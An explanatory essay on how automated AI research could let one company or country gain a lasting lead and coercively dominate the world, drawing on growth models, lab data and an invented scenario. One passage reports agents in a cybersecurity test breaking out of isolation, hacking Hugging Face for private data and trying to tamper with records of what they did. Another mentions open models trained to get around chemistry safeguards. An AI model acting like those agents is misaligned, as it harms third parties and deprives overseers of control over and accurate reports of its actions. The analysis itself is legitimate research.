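# Coercive singleton risk from automated research: how one holder of powerful technology could dominate and dispossess the rest of the world

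## What is a coercive singleton, and what would it take from others?

A coercive singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top gained or keeps its position by force or threats, without the consent of the people it rules. None has ever existed. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss the idea because AI systems that could do the work of scientists and engineers might give whoever controls them a technological lead so large that nobody else could resist. The controller could then take what others own or shut them out of future wealth.

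In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order whose top agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

A singleton need not be tyrannical. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that enforced itself. If the code told its followers to favour one another, then once enough people followed it and could check on each other, holdouts would do better by joining. Eventually world society would act in a coordinated way without a government. A singleton could also contain any number of people with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does, or confine itself to a few background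 rules that its inhabitants hardly notice. On Bostrom's account, every singleton can solve global coordination problems. It could end an arms race, for instance, by stopping anyone from taking part.

Bostrom thought a well-made singleton could prevent certain disasters, including one in which a state, an elite group or a single person gets a decisive technological lead, perhaps through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He added that the party with the lead might then form a singleton of its own. In his note, a singleton could therefore either prevent this disaster or result from it, and the two kinds differ in who agreed to them.

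A singleton is coercive if its subjects never agreed to its rule, or can no longer withdraw their agreement, and it stays in power by force or the threat of force. Policing alone doesn't make it coercive, since every state uses police against people who break its laws, including states whose citizens chose the laws and can change them. Whether a singleton is coercive is also separate from how well people would live under it, because a conqueror might leave everyone rich and a world republic with fair elections might adopt ruinous policies. A company that outgrew the rest of the world economy is hard to classify, because it would have threatened nobody while it grew but might have to start once others demanded a share.

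The phrase "coercive singleton" is rare. Most writing on the same worry uses the terms "AI-enabled power grabs", "extreme power concentration" or "decisive strategic advantage", which mean different things. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile from a careers advice organisation, describes an event in which one person or a small group uses AI to take over economies, militaries and governments. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* uses its title for a condition in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, however they got there.

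In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A party could have this advantage and choose not to use it, and Bostrom treated whether it would as a separate question. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition, so technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

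Such an advantage is hard to identify even in hindsight. Readers argued over examples in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book. One offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men beat millions. Others answered that imported disease, hostage-taking and many local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Readers also disagreed over whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs.

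### What others would lose

The *holder* is the person, AI system or institution that controls the automated research and its results. The holder does not have to be whoever built the technology. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The US military directed its scientists, the government directed the military, and the government answered to an electorate that Bostrom put at about a tenth of the world's adults. Identifying the holder means finding out who in such a chain actually makes the decisions.

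Expropriation means taking others' property, resources or political say without their consent or fair payment. It comes in degrees, the most familiar being loss of property, when the holder seizes land, mines, factories, savings or data centres. Governments have done this to their own citizens and to foreigners many times. Under a singleton, the victims would have no foreign court to appeal to and nowhere to move what they had left.

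People can also lose out while keeping everything they own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that rapid AI progress might bring, considers a nation or company that reaches the resources of the solar system first. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry in space could grow far larger than all industry on Earth. Whoever claimed those resources could come to dominate everyone else without fighting them or making them poorer in absolute terms. People dispute whether asteroids and sunlight belong to everybody or to nobody, and the answer determines whether excluding others from them counts as expropriation. Either way, someone who keeps her house and savings loses most of her bargaining power if her share of the world's wealth falls towards zero.

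At worst, people would lose their political say or their lives. Hadshar describes a future in which the vast majority have no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives. They might still live comfortably, but only for as long as the powerful allowed it. As an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do instead, she cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Political say also protects property, because someone has to enforce property rights, and people with no influence over the enforcer keep what they own only as long as the enforcer lets them.

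### The idea of automated research

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the work that human scientists and engineers do now. AI systems already do part of this work under human direction. The idea of handing over the rest goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

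The question of who would own the machine became prominent later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, treated Good's argument as a problem about growth rates, asking how much more ability a system gains by reinvesting the ability it already has. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he also distinguished local explosions, which happen inside one project, from explosions distributed across many. Ownership matters most in the local case, because one party ends up far ahead of everybody else.

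A year later, a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that whether one project gains an overwhelming lead depends largely on how quickly AI goes from human-level to vastly superhuman. If this takes days or weeks, the first project to begin will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably advance side by side and none will gain such a lead. For anything in between, either outcome is possible. A project with an overwhelming lead could disable its competitors and form a singleton.

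More recent writers have extended the argument from AI that improves AI to AI that speeds up every kind of research, including work on weapons, robots and energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Experts disagree widely about whether any of this leads to domination. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) surveyed what prominent figures have written and described three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others, and they assume that this actor can control the AI. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same progress but think that nobody will keep control. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human jobs without producing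 any military technology that lets one actor prevail over the rest. All three doctrines are forecasts about systems that do not yet exist, so no observed case can show which is right.

### What stops anyone today

Power is unequal now, but no one is close to being a singleton. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as one percent, according to Hadshar's figures. This is partly because anyone who tried to take everything would face people who refused to help, rivals who could hit back, and the tendency of useful technology to spread.

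Even a dictator depends on supporters to administer the state and put down revolts, and they can desert him. Large firms also depend on people, though on a smaller scale. Amazon, for example, needs about 1.5 million workers. Officials can stall, soldiers can mutiny, and employees can strike, leak or resign, which limits what their leaders can do. Automated research could weaken this check by supplying AI systems and robots that do the work of all these people and follow the holder's orders.

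The threat of retaliation can restrain an aggressor without help from anyone inside it. A state that attacks a nuclear power risks its own cities, and a company that robs its neighbours can expect the police to intervene. But automated research might produce missile defences or cyberattacks good enough to stop a retaliatory strike before it lands.

Diffusion is the spread of technology to others by sale, publication, copying, staff movement or theft. It has sometimes been slow, as when China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. It was much faster in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States, and across six strategic technologies that Bostrom compared, the nearest follower was between about one month and five years behind the leader. Spies helped the followers, and so did knowing that the technology was possible. With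 automated research, diffusion might be too slow to check the leader's power. If a leader's research ran at ten times the ordinary pace, it would make forty years' worth of ordinary progress during a four-year lag.

A holder would probably have to overcome all of these obstacles together. If the technology spreads quickly, rivals regain the means to retaliate, even if the holder has a loyal robot police force at home. Automation also need not weaken these obstacles. Hadshar allows that an intelligence explosion might fizzle out and let laggards catch up, or that cheaper ways of running strong models might give many actors equally powerful AI. Bostrom had earlier suggested that wider use of cryptography could make a centrally controlled singleton harder to form.

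Much of this protection would disappear under a bad singleton. When a state goes wrong today, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology comes in, and reformers can learn from better-run neighbours. Bostrom pointed out that none of these remedies would work under a singleton, because nothing would be outside it. He thought a singleton might last forever if its surveillance and other security technology were good enough to suppress internal challengers.

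### A company, a country, the world

Seizing a company, seizing a country and dominating the world are separate achievements, and evidence that one is possible is not evidence that the next is. Corporate takeovers are routine, and military coups still happen, though almost never in mature democracies. Nobody has dominated the world. Hadshar notes that no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so someone who seized any one of them could still be far from dominating the world. Most detailed scenarios for AI-enabled coups end with control of a single country.

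There are specific reasons to doubt that each step would lead to the next. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's post, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's. Grace wrote that the United States might have dominated the world with its early atomic bombs, but a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so for itself. Amadori and colleagues observe that a state that won an AI race might not stay stable at home.

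*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Those means include directors and courts for a company and soldiers and voters for a country, while for the world they are mostly other armed states.

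Corrow, an invented firm, has AI systems that do nearly all its research on chips, batteries and aircraft. After some designs are stolen, the founder persuades the board to let her alone decide who may use the systems and for what. She uses more copies of the software to replace the engineers who might have objected, and within a year the directors are approving decisions they cannot check. By then the government buys its air defences from Corrow. When a minister proposes to nationalise the firm, the drones around the capital stop accepting the ministry's commands. Parliament still meets, but it passes nothing the founder opposes. Three years later she believes that Corrow's new interceptors can stop any missile. She tells other governments to hand over their large data centres, recognise her claim to the Moon's minerals, and submit their future technology laws for her approval. Two refuse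 at first, but they agree after their power grids go down for a week.

The founder took control of the company by winning a boardroom argument and dismissing people, neither of which would have given her control of an army. Drones over one capital cannot stop foreign missiles. People abroad lost nothing until the ultimatum, after which they lost property, a share in new resources and a say in their own laws. She might be wrong about the interceptors, in which case one surviving missile submarine would give the two governments that refused some bargaining power.

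## Could automated research give one holder a lasting lead?

Corrow's founder could defy a ministry and threaten foreign governments because nobody else had caught up with her research systems. A real holder would need a lead that lasted long enough to turn it into wealth or weapons. Today's leads in AI are measured in months. They could widen if AI research speeds itself up, and they would last longer if outsiders could not access the results.

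### How research could speed itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that Good's loop, in which AI designs better AI, could overcome the growing difficulty of research and greatly accelerate progress through software alone.

The usual model of the loop comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain innovation in the whole economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how it applies to AI. Let A be the level of AI technology, which here means how much research a given amount of computing power can do. Let C be the computing power, or compute, that runs the AI researchers. If AI does all the research, total research effort is A times C, and progress follows this equation:

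dA/dt = c (A C)^p A^q

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. When researchers duplicate one another's work, p is below 1 and doubling the effort gives less than double the progress. The exponent q measures how past progress affects the next step. If q is 1, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement. If q is below 1, ideas get harder to find and each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

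If the holder could buy no more chips, C would be fixed. The speed dA/dt would then be proportional to A^(p+q), and percentage growth would be proportional to A^(p+q−1). If p + q is exactly 1, A doubles at regular intervals. If the sum is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, every doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by 23%. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, every doubling cuts that rate by 13%, so the technology keeps improving but its percentage growth slows.

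Taken literally, a sum above 1 means that A becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He points to the time it takes for one AI system to help build a better one. If that time cannot fall towards zero, A can never become infinite, although it can still grow faster than any exponential. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Improving a model after its main training run is quicker, but it is unclear how far that can go.

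### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate a single number, r = p/(1 − q). For q below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when p + q exceeds 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, which they measured by the number of published papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

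Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these estimates are weak. The plausible range includes values of r below 1. Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are used in language models but owe much to work on computer vision. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute, they found that efficiency had grown slightly more slowly than the combined inputs, which puts r just under 1.

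A bigger problem is that researchers also need compute for experiments, and C in the formula covers only the compute that runs the researchers. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers and no more chips for experiments, most of them would be waiting to run one. Ho and Whitfill tried giving experimental compute a weight of about two thirds in research effort, based on how AI companies divide their spending between compute and staff. Only the remaining third then grows with the number of AI researchers, so r falls to a third of its earlier value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain the loop.

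Nobody knows whether that weight is right for automated research. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This suggests that experiments matter a lot to human researchers, but AI researchers might learn to manage with fewer or smaller ones. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, software alone probably cannot produce an explosion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might improve those predictions.

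People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model in which the number of human researchers and the amount of compute are fixed. It separates progress that lets AI do more work per chip from progress that lets AI take over tasks only humans could do. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. For instance, a million programmers may be of little use to a company with only three people who can judge which results to trust. If the model is right, getting more AI work from each chip might not help a holder much until AI can also judge results.

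### A four-month head start

Physical compute currently doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines the two trends and finds that effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, doubles about every 3.7 months. Four months is therefore a reasonable starting doubling time for an example.

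Suppose a leader and a follower both double their AI technology every four months, and the follower started four months later. The leader reaches 2 when the follower is at 1, and 4 when the follower is at 2. The leader stays 2 times ahead for as long as both keep doubling at this rate.

Now suppose that successive doublings take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months, and that the follower starts the same sequence four months after the leader. When the leader finishes its second doubling, in month 6, the follower is only halfway through its first. The table shows the leader's advantage if the follower works alone, and if it copies everything the leader does with a one-month delay.

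| Months since the leader started | Leader's level | Follower working alone | Leader's advantage | Leader's advantage with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 7.5 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 2.8 |

The delay stays at four months, but more and more progress happens in that time. Ord therefore expects a faster loop to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all race more likely.

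Doublings that halve in length are an extreme case, because they require p + q to equal 2, meaning researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. With r between 1.2 and 1.9, and still no duplication, the leader would be only about 2.6 to 4.4 times ahead after four doublings. The four doublings would take ten to fourteen months in total, instead of seven and a half.

Whether the lead lasts depends on how the acceleration ends. If doublings never get shorter than half a month, a four-month delay eventually amounts to eight doublings, or a factor of 256. If progress stops at a ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling four months after the leader. The leader then has only those four months to use its advantage in a way the follower cannot undo.

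Copying after a month cuts the final advantage in the table from 8.7 to 2.8. The gap still widens, because the follower stays a month behind while the leader advances further each month. To hold the gap steady, the follower would have to keep shortening the delay. A single theft of everything the leader had would bring the follower level at once, and with equal compute it could then keep pace. With half the leader's compute and p = 1, each of its doublings would take twice as long as the leader's, and the gap would reopen.

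Stolen methods are also less useful to a thief with few chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that algorithmic advances have mostly helped when used with large amounts of compute. In the extreme version of their model, better algorithms add nothing until the owner has enough compute to use them. That would protect a leader with large data centres against most thieves, but the leader's own progress would also slow if it ran short of chips.

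A holder's 8.7-fold lead in AI technology would not carry over equally to every other field. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts slower gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, including drug development. A company could therefore lead by years in programming and by very little in missile defence. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could become large differences in power over the world.

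### How much research AI does now

Most evidence about automated research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand in its early days, began taking short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. Anthropic says that by May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved, up from low single digits in January 2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a system can write a lot of code without producing any good ideas.

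Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports an R&D Automation Index that tries to measure more than code. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the same kind of system did the work and judged who had led it. Leading a quarter of the work also does not make research a quarter faster. If the index measured shares of researchers' time, and AI finished its share instantly, research could go at most about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%.

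In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is the company's own measurement, and people still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

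OpenAI is using these systems heavily. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the jump after late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that their employer wants them to try the agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

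Outside tests have had weaker results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat run on one of the papers with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, but they are closer to real research than a benchmark with a known answer.

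METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI models on a narrower task: speeding up the training of a small language model. People had already made this training about 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and that they made only small contributions. Human contributors had needed roughly 16 hours for each one-percent gain, mostly because so many of their ideas did not work.

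*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to orchard robots that so far pick the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easier research problems. If that stays true, agents could give every laboratory a quick burst of progress and then leave them all facing the same hard problems.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI to engineers. Anthropic engineers have since reported working about four times as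 fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed.

So the loop probably did not sustain itself over that period, especially since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent jump. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

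### Keeping the results private

Tight holding means keeping research systems and their results from outsiders through secrecy, security, restricted access or export bans. So far, it doesn't seem to have worked for long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones, a gap that Chan and colleagues cite as a possible check on concentrated power. Anyone with enough chips can download an open model and run it, and its developer cannot take it back.

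The example also uses a four-month head start. At today's pace, that gives the leader about twice the effective compute, which is a useful commercial advantage but far too little for conquest. However, the lag comes from a period when the leading companies sold access to their models, published some of their methods and lost staff to one another. A holder that stopped doing these things might stay ahead for longer. The lag also leaves out anything a company has built but not yet shown anyone, because outsiders can only compare models they know about.

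AI companies have begun to hold back some of their models' abilities. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at both attacking and defending computer systems. OpenAI limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). There are good safety reasons for both decisions, since a tool that finds weaknesses in software can help criminals. But these restrictions leave each developer and its chosen partners with abilities that everyone else lacks.

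In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Outsiders could read the results but could not use the model, and OpenAI decided when they would find out about it. A company could also use an unreleased model for research on chips or batteries and publish nothing.

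However, a company that kept its best AI systems secret would lose some revenue while its rivals went on selling theirs. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, revenue from better AI buys more chips, which make AI better still. The company might still keep this up for a while, because outside investment funds much of AI companies' spending. Ho and Whitfill suggest that companies might put automating AI research ahead of wider economic uses, in which case progress could accelerate sharply before most of the world noticed.

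### Would automation stop the leaks?

Researchers are one of the main routes by which technology spreads, and automation could close that route. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, any of whom can take ideas to a new employer, talk to friends or sell documents to a foreign government. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The company might then need only a few dozen people who understood its methods, and it could pay them well and watch them closely. AI might also make some discoveries that no human ever learned about, so a disgruntled employee would have less to give away.

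Automation has not yet reduced the number of people at leading AI companies who might leak information. Staff numbers at these companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, even as AI took over more of the coding.

Automation also makes the remaining leaks more valuable. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the whole research team, whereas a human researcher who leaves her employer leaves the rest of her team behind. The thief needs compute to run the model, but he doesn't need to persuade anyone to move to another country or wait years for new recruits to learn the work.

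Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it. Lermen cites an experiment in which researchers trained open models on leading models' answers to chemistry questions. The open models gained dangerous chemistry skills that the leading models' safeguards were meant to withhold. A holder can prevent this by selling no access, but it loses the revenue. Selling only to trusted customers lowers the risk, but the holder then has to watch those customers too.

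The automated researchers might cause leaks themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. These agents were bringing information in, but similar internet access could also let them send a company's secrets out.

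People would struggle to monitor the AI researchers' output. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time staff could read. The holder would have to rely on other AI systems to guard its secrets, and a rival might try to hack or mislead those too.

Even if leaks continued, they would have to arrive quickly to help a follower. At the present pace, a follower working from three-month-old information is less than a factor of two behind. If each of the leader's doublings took half a month, the same delay would put the follower behind by a factor of 64.

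## Could the holder outgrow everyone else without using force?

The holder of a research lead still has to turn its knowledge into factories, robots and power stations, or into weapons. Tom Davidson examines the gentler route, economic growth, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. He tentatively concludes that a country or alliance leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone, if it tried hard to keep its technology to itself. He deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop it.

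### Why the bigger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. If the United States produces eight times as much as Britain today, it will still produce eight times as much in a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. At present a country can build more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. With robots and AI it could, and the new workers would produce the output that pays for still more of them. That alone would give fast but steady growth. A bigger economy can also pay for more research, however, and research makes every worker more productive, so the growth rate itself would rise. Growth of this kind is superexponential. Davidson illustrates it with an equation:

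Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so bigger economies grow faster. If k = 0.001 and two economies of 60 and 40 do not trade, the larger starts out growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
|---|---|---|---|
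| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy's share falls from 40% to 2%, even though it nearly triples in size and nobody takes anything from it. It follows the same path as the larger economy, always eight years and four months behind. That delay matters little at first, when the larger economy takes just over eight years to double, but much more by year 16.5, when it doubles in about a month.

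Two months after the last row of the table, the denominator reaches zero and the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. No real economy can do this, because factories take time to build and energy and materials are finite. The growth rate must stop rising at some point, and the equation is useful only before then.

The argument works even if growth stays far from infinite. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 1.5 times the size of its rival's, as in the table. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times larger and produces more than 99% of their combined output. He thinks the best possible technology could plausibly allow economies to double in weeks.

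### Trade and supply chains

If the two economies in the table traded freely, each would benefit from the other's growth. In the simplest case, both would grow as one economy of 100, starting at 10% a year, and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. An economy's growth therefore depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it refused to trade while all other countries traded with one another, its share would fall to about 1% by year 13 under the same equation.

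Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. He thinks an AI lead might get a country to that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70%. But Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half, so it is weak evidence that the United States could rise much faster from a quarter of world output to more than half.

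An alliance could start closer to the threshold. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5% of world output, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Chips, for example, depend on ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines other countries would struggle to reproduce. Davidson imagines a leader with over half of world output cutting off trade, and every country's output falling to a third of its previous level. The leader would still be the largest economy and could still outgrow the rest. It might also avoid the loss by separating gradually, or by threatening to separate in order to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead.

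He argues that the cost would be small if the leader waited until growth was fast, and the equation supports this. If the larger economy in the table lost two thirds of its output at the start, it would need 33 years to recover, but if it lost the same share at year 16.5, it would need four months.

His reply relies on the losses being roughly equal. If the larger economy fell from 60 to 20 and the smaller only from 40 to 27, the smaller one would be ahead and would pull away. A leader without ASML's machines could easily lose more. ASML could also demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and work with a rival that had caught up in AI.

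### Copying

Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. According to Davidson, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign companies can also buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own models on a leading model's answers.

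The leader's own companies would spread its technology further, because carrying out AI's designs and instructions would require factories, raw materials and manual workers, which are mostly abroad. Davidson describes American AI directing workers in existing German factories to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could help build the next generation. The German government could tax the output, and if several American AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the profit.

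A country trying to outgrow the world would have to stop many such deals. Each deal benefits both companies and raises the leading country's income. But the buyer's country also learns how to make the technology, and the seller has no reason to charge for what other foreign firms learn. The government would have to ban the sale or make the buyer pay for that knowledge as well. It would have to do this across whole industries, against the wishes of its own companies and of citizens who would be poorer as a result. A foreign competitor might take the lost business anyway.

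This is why Davidson thinks the leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks an American-led bloc is the most likely to attempt this, by extending today's export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries. But the bloc's members would have to trust one another not to shut each other out in the same way. China and its allies could do the same as the American-led bloc if China led. A small group that had seized a government might also try, since it would care less about the lost income.

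Technology can also reach followers too late for them to keep up. ChatGDP, a blog on economic growth, notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali. In the blog's main scenario, AI raises growth in the richest economies to 18% a year over 15 years, and developing countries follow the same path ten years late. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

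The delay might not stay at ten years. In ChatGDP's model, a country switches to machines when they become cheaper than its workers. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers there than in the leading economy, and the cost of machines halves every three years, the country adopts them about ten years late. But if the cost halved every three months, the delay would be only about ten months. Faster progress would then shorten the delay in proportion, and the follower would fall no further behind.

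How quickly followers could copy the leader's products probably depends on whether they have strong AI. Without it, their engineers would take about as long to understand a new robot as they do now, and the leader might have replaced it by then. Engineers with strong AI could work much faster. Followers might have such AI if competing companies sold it to them, or if the leader's software progress stopped and they caught up before most of the new factories were built. So a holder that wanted to outgrow the world would have to restrict access to its AI systems as well as to the products they design.

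A leader that restricts access to its technology loses some of the benefits of wide use. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. In the model, the leader learns from wide use how to improve its AI and earns money for more hardware, while diffusion narrows the gaps. Even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance if this feedback is stronger than the forces that narrow the gaps, but the follower catches up if it is weaker.

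In Sytsma's simulations, a leader can reach lasting dominance this way without an intelligence explosion. The follower has a much better chance of preventing this if it acts while the gap is small. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably, and he presents his results as possible dynamics, not forecasts. The results still suggest that a leader that sold nothing would lose useful experience as well as revenue.

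### Claiming the sunlight

A lead in technology cannot last forever if technology has a ceiling. A country with a quarter of the Earth's resources might reach 90% of world output because its machines are better. Once it runs out of improvements to make, the others copy what it has, and its share falls back towards a quarter.

Davidson argues that the leading country could prevent this by claiming new resources while it was ahead. These could include the high seas, but solar energy in space is by far the largest resource. If the country claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output, followers could later match all its technology and still produce only about a tenth of the total.

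It is less clear whether a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, leaving its share unchanged, especially if others realised what was at stake and sent their own machines. Davidson thinks a leader might take more than its share if arriving first brought a large advantage, or if it could convince other countries that it would respect their independence. An early start could bring such an advantage if machines in space built more machines. An industry that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large as one that began a year later. Davidson leaves open whether the race would work like this, and he assumes that raw materials would not run short.

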